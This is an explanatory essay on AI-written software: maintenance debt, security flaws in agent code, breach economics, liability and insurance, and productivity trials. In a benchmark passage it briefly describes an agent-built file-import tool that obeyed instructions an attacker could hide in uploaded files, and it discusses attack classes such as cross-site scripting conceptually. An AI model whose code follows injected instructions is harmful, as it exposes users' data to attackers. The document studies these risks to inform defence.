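If agents will do most of the maintenance, it matters how well they can work with one another's code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from real projects and had agents write replacements that passed the existing tests. They then had an agent do the next task in the project's history twice, once starting from the human version and once from the agent's.

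Agents succeeded less often on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and two open models, all much weaker than today's best. Standard complexity scores mostly did not predict which tasks would go wrong. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. A higher complexity score therefore may not mean that code is harder to maintain, at least when agents do the maintenance.

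Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, distinguished code that was awkward to work with from code that was already broken. They built 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks and had agents attempt each later task twice, once on the developers' earlier work and once on the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. When the program also had to pass all the tests from earlier tasks, the gap grew to 14 points.

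Most of that gap came from existing faults. Two-thirds of the agent-written versions already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of attempts that started from those versions ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already done, agents did about as well as they did on human code. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of their own code (confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

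The two studies don't fully agree, because the agents' code in Patel's experiment had also passed the existing tests and still caused trouble. Pan's tasks were small (the developers' own solutions changed a median of 17 lines), so awkward structure had little chance to cause problems. Still, both studies suggest that much of the debt an agent inherits is wrong behaviour that the tests available at the time didn't catch.

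### Leaving the debt for a better model

Many people who accept untidy AI code expect a better model to clean it up cheaply later. Suppose a firm could pay $10,000 for a cleanup today or $2,000 in a year. Waiting saves $8,000, so the firm should wait if the untidy code will cost it less than that in the meantime. If the firm will probably discard the program within the year, it has even more reason to wait.

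Recent rewrites show that replacing code has become much faster and cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. The engineer who did most of the work said the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the project would once have taken a team a year or two.

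AI can also reduce the time spent on upkeep. In Shore's model, AI speeds up writing new code but not upkeep, though he mentions that it could do both. After three years, upkeep takes 55% of the team's time. If AI halved the time needed for all upkeep, including that of old code, and doubled the speed of new work, output would more than triple, from 0.45 to 1.45 months' worth of code per month.

This argument is probably right for some programs, but a program can be rewritten cheaply only if it has good tests and a known purpose, and if someone can judge the result.

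Tests matter most because nobody can safely rewrite half a million lines without a quick way to find what broke. In Pan's experiment, agents had no measurable trouble with their own code once it passed every earlier test. But the agents never saw those tests, and most of the code failed some of them. A firm whose tests cover little of its program may hand a future model faults that nobody has recorded. The model could write the missing tests, but if it bases them on the program's present behaviour, it will treat existing mistakes as correct.

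That is why someone also has to know what the program is for. In a translation such as Bun's, the old version largely settles what the new one should do, but the returns app's code is a less reliable guide. If it counts a refund twice when a customer sends back two items in one parcel, an exact rewrite will do so too. The code might also hold every refund above $500 for three days, either as a precaution against fraud or because the first draft happened to do so. If the agent wrote that rule in response to a one-line request that nobody kept, there may be no one left who knows which, and a more capable model can't recover the reason for the rule if nobody ever decided on it.

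The third requirement is hard to meet at this scale. At 500 lines an hour, a programmer would need 1,600 hours to read GitHub's 800,000 lines, or about ten months full-time. The people in charge must have relied heavily on tests and on knowing where mistakes would matter. Sumner created Bun, and GitHub's engineer had a team for support, but a warehouse that bought its app because it had no programmer can't easily tell whether a rewrite is better than the original, although it can afford the tokens to make one.

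Both examples are also favourable ones. Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and GitHub, which sells Copilot, each had unusual expertise and a reason to publicise a success. The $120,000 excludes salaries, and the rewrites are too recent to show how much upkeep the new code will need. Vanlightly points out that even tidy code needs security updates and must be adapted when the systems around it change.

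A firm that decides to wait for a better model can make the later cleanup easier by putting a little work now into tests and notes on what each rule is for. Waiting is a poor strategy for security flaws, because attackers may exploit them before a better model is available to fix them.

### Documents and knowledge bases

Documents can also build up maintenance debt. In a June 2026 Harvard Business Review article, Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport, who teach management at Oxford and Babson College, described "knowledge decay". According to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026), they argue that as poor AI-written material builds up over months, a company's staff stop trusting its documents, make decisions based on bad information and develop less expertise of their own. The Next Web notes that the article draws on existing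 evidence and adds no new data, and that nobody has tested the idea in a controlled study.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 pages of internal guidance and 3% are wrong, but nobody knows which. Staff consult the pages 1,000 times a month and spend two minutes each time confirming what they read. This checking is the interest on the debt, and it takes 33 hours a month. Repaying the principal would mean reading every page, at five minutes each, and correcting the 30 bad ones, at twenty minutes each. That would take 93 hours, which the firm would recover in under three months if staff no longer had to check.

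Without such a cleanup, mistakes can spread. A new page that draws on five old ones has a 14% chance of using at least one that is wrong (1 − 0.97^5). An AI system that answers staff questions from the same pages could repeat the error many times a day without anyone opening the original.

Documents are harder to repair than code in one way, because a firm can't run a page of guidance to see whether it fails. A wrong delivery deadline can go unnoticed until a shipment is late. But documents are often easier to discard. If staff never open 600 of the 1,000 pages, the firm can archive those and check only the other 400, which takes about 37 hours if they contain the same share of errors as the full set.

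## Security debt and who pays when it falls due

Suppose the warehouse's returns app lets customers track their refunds on a web page whose URL ends in the return number, such as 1041. A customer who changes this to 1042 sees someone else's name, address and purchases. The app has security debt, meaning vulnerabilities, known or unknown, that remain in software people are using. It has this debt even though it does everything the warehouse asked for and its code may be tidy and easy to change.

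A firm can put off the cost of maintenance debt by leaving the code alone, but this doesn't work for security debt, because an attacker may exploit a flaw at any time, even in a program that nobody has touched for years. Until then the flaw doesn't slow anyone down, so staff have no reason to suspect it. Much of the eventual cost may fall on the customers whose details leak. Like colleagues who receive workslop, they suffer from someone else's flawed work, but unlike those colleagues, they can't inspect it first.

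### How often models write insecure code

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes a test of 11 new models on 80 coding tasks, each with both secure and insecure solutions. On average, the models' code passed the security check 56% of the time, compared with 55% in Veracode's first report. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time. The previous year's best model scored 72%, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026).

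The pass rate varied widely by type of flaw. Models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form, but only 15% of those for cross-site scripting. If a site displays visitors' text without neutralising it, an attacker can use cross-site scripting to post a comment that runs as a program in other people's browsers. The average therefore depends on the mix of tasks, since a test with equal numbers of these two kinds would give 49%, and one with three times as many SQL injection tasks would give 66%.

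The results therefore don't mean that 44% of all AI code has a security hole, since most code doesn't involve such a choice. The Next Web adds that the prompts didn't ask for security and the models worked without agents, safeguards or human review. Veracode sells tools that find and fix security flaws, so it gains from alarming results. Its averages are also slightly inconsistent. It gives 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones, so the average over both groups can't be 56%. The 56% may cover only the newest models.

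*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, an academic study by Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), found more progress across three generations of seven model families. They had 32 models write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, again without mentioning security, and then attacked the programs to find the vulnerable ones. In every family, the newest main model wrote more working, secure programs than the oldest did. Still, 13% of all programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% of those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked but were insecure.

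OpenAI's main models improved on cross-site scripting until none of their working programs had the flaw, while Alibaba's Qwen models made no progress. Veracode's average can stay flat despite such gains if weaker models join the test each year. Veracode also tests Java, which the academic study didn't, and models passed only 30% of the time in that language.

A newer model can also be less secure than the one it replaces. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, did worse than its predecessor on most of the 16 types of flaw that were hardest for the models.

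Agents that can run and test their own code still leave many flaws in it. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities for *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They removed the faulty code from each project and asked six agents to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of the tasks, but it both worked and was secure in only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 had the best score.

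In one task, the agent Kimi K3 wrote a tool for importing files and 33 checks for it. The tool passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it obeyed instructions that an attacker could hide in an uploaded file. Someone who tried the tool with ordinary files would have found nothing wrong.

These scores are a poor guide to everyday code. Wu and colleagues chose flaws that had needed long repairs in large projects, and developers had already let them all through, so the test can't show whether agents write less secure code than people. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, and its Qwen model helped write the tests, though it ranked in the middle.

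Adding one sentence to the instructions to ask for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of code that was both working and secure from 25% to 46%, while the share that worked hardly changed. Two other models gained 16 and 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. The added sentence did little to reduce flaws that depend on how people will use the program. An agent can tell from the code that a list might overflow, but the warehouse would have to tell it that customers mustn't see one another's returns.

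### Flaws in apps that people already use

Laboratory tests don't show how many flaws survive until an app has users. The best evidence on this comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI agent, usually without reading the code. The researchers found 9,041 open-source apps in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and audited a random sample of 200 that were live on the web. AI agents searched for flaws, and two of the researchers then checked whether an attacker could exploit them.

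They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated two-thirds of them high or critical. At least one turned up in 91% of the apps. In 64% of them, the app failed to control who could see or change something, as the returns app does. One app let people log in without a correct password. The agent had left a note in the code to add the password check later, but nobody had.

One of the audited apps, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information and had another flaw that would have let an attacker take over its server. Deng and colleagues also cite an official vulnerability record from 2025 about sites built with Lovable, a service that turns descriptions into apps. The sites' databases had such weak access rules that strangers could read users' data without logging in. The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Neither case shows that criminals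 accessed the exposed data.

The 91% applies to public projects built in a median of about eight days. A company that reviews its code should do better. The study has no comparison group of human-written apps. The security organisation OWASP reports access-control failures in only 3.7% of applications, but the researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly because OWASP covers different software and detects flaws differently.

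Established projects have fewer problems per change. In Liu and colleagues' study of AI commits, 5,142 of 302,579 commits, or 1.7%, introduced a possible security problem. But if every commit has an independent 1.7% chance of introducing one, a project with 100 commits has an 82% chance of at least one. An automatic checker flagged these possible problems, and many would be harmless unless someone later used the code in a riskier way.

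Human oversight can also fail when programmers are too confident in code they wrote with AI. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant in the experiment is now out of date, but a programmer who feels sure of the code still has less reason to check it.

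### Attacks have become cheaper

A hacker who wants to profit will attack a system when the value of what is inside, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose a small firm's customer list is worth $500 to a hacker and an attempt has a 5% chance of success. The attempt is worth $25 on average, so a hacker who would spend $200 worth of time on it will leave the firm alone. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $5, the firm becomes a target even though its software hasn't changed.

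Deng's audit gives a rough price for such a search. It used 2.85 billion tokens, or about 14 million per app. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, that would be less than $30 per app if nearly all of them were input. The agents had the source code, which an attacker often lacks, but anyone can download an open-source app's code.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 24 November 2026). Attackers combine hacking software with cheap open models, or with commercial models they buy access to from illegal resellers. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, but an attacker can now find a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency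 also said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

In Japan, businesses must report leaks of personal data to a regulator. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists 166 reports of unauthorised access in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year.

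Some of that increase may be double counting, since a supplier and its client can both report the same incident. The regulator's table doesn't record how the attackers got in. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the website Nippon.com, says attackers used AI tools in many of the attacks, but nobody has shown how many of the attacks exploited code that AI had written.

The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the agency said AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It didn't say how many attacks there had been or name the victims. Together with the British and Japanese reports, the warning is good evidence that flawed software has become riskier to run. A firm that estimated its breach risk a year ago should probably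 raise the estimate, even if its code hasn't changed.

### Whether AI repairs can keep up

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a speech by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities the previous month, and large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update.

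If defenders find most flaws first, AI could eventually make software safer. That is plausible for the Linux kernel, which has many skilled maintainers. Outside such projects, the evidence is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues found that AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many possible security problems as they fixed. In one project, GitHub Copilot added code that could have let an attacker run commands on the server, and a later Copilot-assisted commit removed it.

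*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that models' ability to repair flaws was unrelated to their ability to avoid them when writing code. A firm would do better to pay for a separate security review than to assume that a strong model has written secure code. Using a different model for the review may help. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the best agent wrote working and secure code in 25% of the tasks, and at least one of the six agents did so in 44%, though a reviewer would still have to recognise the secure version.

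David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences aren't yet reliable enough. A firm also loses sales if its own repair agent crashes its website, while an attacker whose agent crashes it loses little.

Attacks on neglected software are likely to come long before the repairs. An attacker only has to find the flaw, whereas a defender also has to write, test and install a patch. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* urges organisations to get ready for patches that will address decades of technical debt. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. If they need a day to exploit it and a firm installs patches once a month, the firm is exposed for about two weeks on average.

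The returns app may never get a patch. The warehouse is its only user, so no supplier is looking for flaws in it, and the warehouse has no programmer. It could pay an agent to audit the app, but it would first have to suspect a problem, then decide which of the reported flaws were real. In Deng's audit, the AI agents reported 2,125 distinct flaws, and only 56% of those survived the later checks.

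Safer defaults can protect software whose owner never thinks about security. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, among working programs that check digital signatures, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library won't run until the programmer names the type of signature to accept, so the model has to make the safe choice. A service such as Lovable could similarly block strangers from every new database unless the owner decided otherwise. It could also scan all the apps it hosts, including those whose owners have forgotten them.

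### When the firm gains and its users lose

Suppose a firm saves $20,000 by having an agent build a customer app and skipping the security review. This adds 2 percentage points to its yearly risk of a breach. A breach would cost the firm $500,000 in repairs, legal fees and lost business, and cost its users $2 million through fraud and the time they spend dealing with it.

The firm saves $20,000, and its expected extra loss in the first year is $10,000 (2% of $500,000), so it comes out $10,000 ahead. Its users' expected loss is $40,000, which makes the decision a net loss of $30,000 for the firm and its users together.

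The result depends heavily on the added risk:

| Added yearly risk of a breach | Firm's expected loss | Users' expected loss | Firm's first-year result | First-year result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,500 | $10,000 | +$17,500 | +$7,500 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $40,000 | +$10,000 | −$30,000 |
| 4% | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 | −$80,000 |
| 8% | $40,000 | $160,000 | −$20,000 | −$180,000 |

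Skipping the review makes sense for everyone combined only if the added risk is below 0.8%, but the firm gains in the first year as long as the added risk is below 4%. As attacks get cheaper, the added risk rises above 4% for more firms, which gives them a reason of their own to pay for a review. Their users' losses grow four times as fast as the firms' losses.

The firm saves money once but carries the added risk of a breach every year. If that risk is 2% a year, the firm's expected losses equal its saving after two years. When users' losses are included, this takes less than five months. The firm may not notice, because it has a 90% chance of going five years without the extra breach (0.98^5).

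The firm's incentive to repair the flaw also depends on how long it plans to keep the app. Suppose the firm learns of the flaw, a repair costs $15,000, and it will retire the app in a year. The repair would save the firm only $10,000, so it has a financial reason to leave the flaw alone, even though the repair would prevent $50,000 of expected losses in total.

One flaw can also harm many firms and their customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on Plaid on 13 November led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 other companies that used its customer information service, KARTE. The article doesn't link the breach to AI-written code, but it shows that a firm can't find all its security debt by checking its own code, since some of the debt is in software it rents.

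### Liability and insurance

A firm that has to compensate its users has more reason to pay for a review. In the example with a 2% risk, paying a quarter of the users' losses, or $500,000 per breach, would remove the firm's first-year gain. If it had to pay for all their losses, it would lose $30,000 in the first year, the same as the loss for everyone combined.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves some of this cost to manufacturers. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the buyer's computer or a remote server, but exempts free open-source software that developers supply outside a business. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Weak security or a missing security update can make a product defective, and a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker.

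The EU adopted the directive in 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, so the old rules still apply to an app already on sale unless the maker changes it substantially. A claimant's position may be less certain in a country that misses the deadline.

The directive would do little for the customers of the returns app. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. A leak of names and addresses isn't on that list. Customers in the EU could instead claim under data-protection law if the firm had broken that law, but they would have to show that the leak harmed them. If 10,000 users share a loss of $2 million equally, each loses $200, and few people will go to court over that.

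Liability also has no effect beyond what a firm can pay. A start-up with $200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, however much its users claim. At a 2% annual risk, its expected loss is at most $4,000 a year, so even full liability would leave it $16,000 ahead in the first year.

Insurance could pay the users when the firm can't. If the premium reflected the risk, the firm would also see, before any breach, what skipping a review costs. In the example, the fair premium for the added risk would be $10,000 a year for the firm's own losses, or $50,000 if the policy also covered full liability to users. But an insurer that can't tell reviewed code from unreviewed code has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium, so a firm that skips review still keeps the money it saves.

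Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and directors' liability policies. Firms usually insure against data breaches under a separate cyber policy, so these exclusions don't necessarily leave a breach uncovered. A firm with an AI-built app would have to check both policies to know whether a breach is covered.

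Insurers have reason to worry about AI because it may give many firms the same security flaw. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms that each have an independent 2% annual risk of a $500,000 loss, it can expect about 20 claims a year, or $10 million. But if all 1,000 firms built their apps with a service that gave every database the same weak access rules, a single discovery of that flaw could cost the insurer $500 million.

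An insurer could instead make a security test a condition of cover. If a $5,000 test and the resulting repairs halved the added risk in the example, expected losses would fall by $5,000 a year for the firm and $20,000 a year for its users. The firm's expected saving would pay for the test in the first year if the repairs were cheap.

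## Measured effects on productivity and cost

Rework, maintenance and security breaches reduce what a firm gains from cheap AI output. To find out how much of the gain is left, the firm has to measure productivity, not only speed. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, defines a software team's productivity as the value it produces divided by the money it spends. By this definition, a team that finishes sooner is more productive only if the work is still worth as much and costs no more.

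Researchers measure productivity at three levels. For a task, they usually compare how long people take with and without AI. For a firm, they compare what it produces with what it spends on staff and tools. For an economy, statisticians divide total output by hours worked.

A large gain on a task can shrink to very little in the firm's accounts. Suppose a programmer works 160 hours a month and spends 30% of that time, or 48 hours, writing code, which is the middle of the 25% to 35% range that Dubach (2026) gives for software work. AI doubles the programmer's coding speed, which saves 24 hours, but reviewing and repairing the code takes 10 more hours. A month's work now takes 146 hours, so the programmer produces about 10% more. If customers have no use for half of the extra features, the value of the work rises by only 5%, and the firm still has to pay for the AI. If the firm's new customers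 all come from a competitor with a similar product, national output hardly changes.

### The first experiments

Early experiments mostly found large gains on short, well-defined tasks. Programmers with GitHub Copilot built a small web server in 55.8% less time. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) calls this a 55.8% increase in productivity, but someone who needs 44.2% of the time can build 2.26 times as many servers per hour, an increase of 126%. People also completed writing tasks faster with AI and got better grades. In customer support, according to Lijo, less-skilled agents with AI resolved 30% more problems per hour, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled agents gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

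Gains were smaller when researchers counted everything that people did at work. Three field experiments with 4,867 software developers found that Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. One analysis found that weekly code submissions rose by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and by about 8% at the consultancy Accenture. All these results come from models that are now long out of date.

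### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial that contradicted this pattern. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

Lijo reanalysed the trial's data and found that the typical task took 19% longer with AI, while total hours rose by 24%. The total rose more because times varied more with AI, and a few very slow tasks add more to the total than to the typical time. With a statistical method suited to the trial's small number of developers, the 95% confidence interval for the 19% figure runs from just below zero to 42%.

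AI may have sped up some tasks even if it slowed developers on average. Lijo calculates that it could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is so wide because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. For example, if four tasks took 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours with AI, and four similar ones took 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours without it, AI may have added an hour to every task. The recorded times would be the same if AI had cut two tasks from 3 and 4 hours to 2 and 3, and lengthened the other two from 1 and 2 hours to 4 and 5.

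METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

METR thinks these figures understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI, and AI would shorten seven of them by 4% and the other three by 50%. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial measures a saving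 of 4%, when the average over all ten is about 18%.

METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Timing was also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. METR therefore treats the trial as very weak evidence of the size of the gain, though it believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The comparison is good because both groups had to reach the same measured result. But it compares two models, so it doesn't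 show how much either helps compared with working without AI, and few office tasks have a result that can be graded by timing it.

### What workers say they gain

Surveys give much larger figures than trials, partly because people tend to report speed when researchers want to know about value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a worker might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If the dashboard was worth only an hour's effort, the worker built it ten times as fast but produced no more value than in an hour of ordinary work.

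Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so people with strong views on AI may be over-represented.

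Reported savings can also fall while the tools get better. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Developers may now be comparing today's AI with last year's rather than with working without AI, or correcting AI output may be taking up more of the time it saves. Engineering leaders reported spending more time on such corrections than developers did, which fits the evidence that senior staff do much of the work of fixing workslop.

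Tech.co, a business technology site, asked 300 small-business owners and executives how long they spend reviewing and editing AI work for every hour they use AI. The average was 16 minutes, or 26% of an hour, but Tech.co's headline misreports this as 26% of the time *saved*. If an hour with AI replaces three hours of work by hand, it saves two hours, and 16 minutes of checking takes up 13% of that. If it replaces only 80 minutes of work, it saves 20 minutes, and the checking takes up 80% of that.

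The owners who spent less than five minutes per hour on review saved the least time. This might mean that checking saves more time than it takes, or only that people who use AI for trivial jobs have little to check and little time to save.

### Firms that count finished changes

The largest recent studies count pull requests in company records, which are better evidence than memory. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before anyone merges it into the main program.

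Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI when the company introduced these agents in January 2026. They used the output of engineers who had neither tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents. Over the next four months, adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain didn't fade, unlike the gain in the study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no effect, which suggests that adopters weren't already exceeding the prediction before the rollout.

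These engineers had used other versions of Copilot for years, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to existing AI tools. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. They point out that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records for 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target.

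AI explains only part of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised a developer's output by 46%. About 12 percentage points of that came as soon as the developer adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. The remainder of the doubling coincided with a general rise in output, perhaps because of the target or because AI was also reviewing everyone's code. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

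The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that engineers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. A more serious limitation for other firms is that the gain was 44% in code projects the company had started since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it wasn't statistically significant. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI use, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

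The amount of code a firm produces can rise much faster than what the firm achieves with it. According to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling, and the assumption is wrong if an agent writes three lines where a person would write one.

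METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured results instead of code. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, this is unusual evidence that AI can speed up work on a firm's main product and not only its paperwork, though few firms have staff who know so much about AI.

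### Why faster coding may not mean faster delivery

Writing code faster doesn't get it to customers any faster if it has to wait for review. Suppose a team submits 28 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 30. With AI, the team submits 40. It writes 43% more code but delivers only 7% more, and the review queue grows by ten pull requests every week.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026 on the commercial testing service CircleCI. On a typical day, 40% more new features were in progress than at the start of the year, but most teams weren't shipping faster. Code quality didn't seem to be the obstacle, because the share of successful builds had recovered from a five-year low. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), which covers 670 companies,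 also finds that faster coding isn't leading to faster delivery. CircleCI and Jellyfish both sell tools for managing software teams, so they gain if managers worry about bottlenecks.

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys people who work in software delivery. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 responses and concluded that AI amplifies whatever an organisation already does well or badly. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, adds that AI increased the amount of software teams delivered, but often made it less stable. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements were real but not huge. DORA reported the improvements in standard deviations, which measure how much respondents differ from one another, so a manager can't convert them into extra releases per month.

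Another DORA report, from May 2026, covered the return on AI spending. According to a podcast episode about the report, DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026), productivity dips for one to three months after a team adopts AI and then rises. A firm that tries AI for six weeks could therefore reject a tool that would have paid off. But a vendor can also use the expected dip to excuse a tool that will never pay off, so a buyer should decide in advance how long to wait.

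### Whether anyone checked the work afterwards

Most of these studies measure time or volume only up to delivery. A small exception is Lijo's analysis of data from METR's first trial. After a reviewer had commented on a change, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing it if they had used AI and 9.7 minutes if they hadn't, though the difference could be due to chance. In METR's second trial, some developers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, which makes the time savings harder to interpret. The Microsoft study didn't measure quality.

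Of these studies, He et al. followed the work furthest, through review and past merging. As the number of pull requests tripled, each reviewer had to handle twice as many, and the company handed much of the reviewing to AI. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Yet programmers didn't undo merged changes more often than before or have to make more fixes after merging.

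This result is encouraging, but someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo or fix the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code. Security holes and tangled structure could also take longer to surface than the study lasted. The company accepted these risks, which nobody has yet measured, and so avoided the bottleneck that other teams report.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case outside software. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and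 that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna kept using AI after reversing part of its policy. In November 2025, it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

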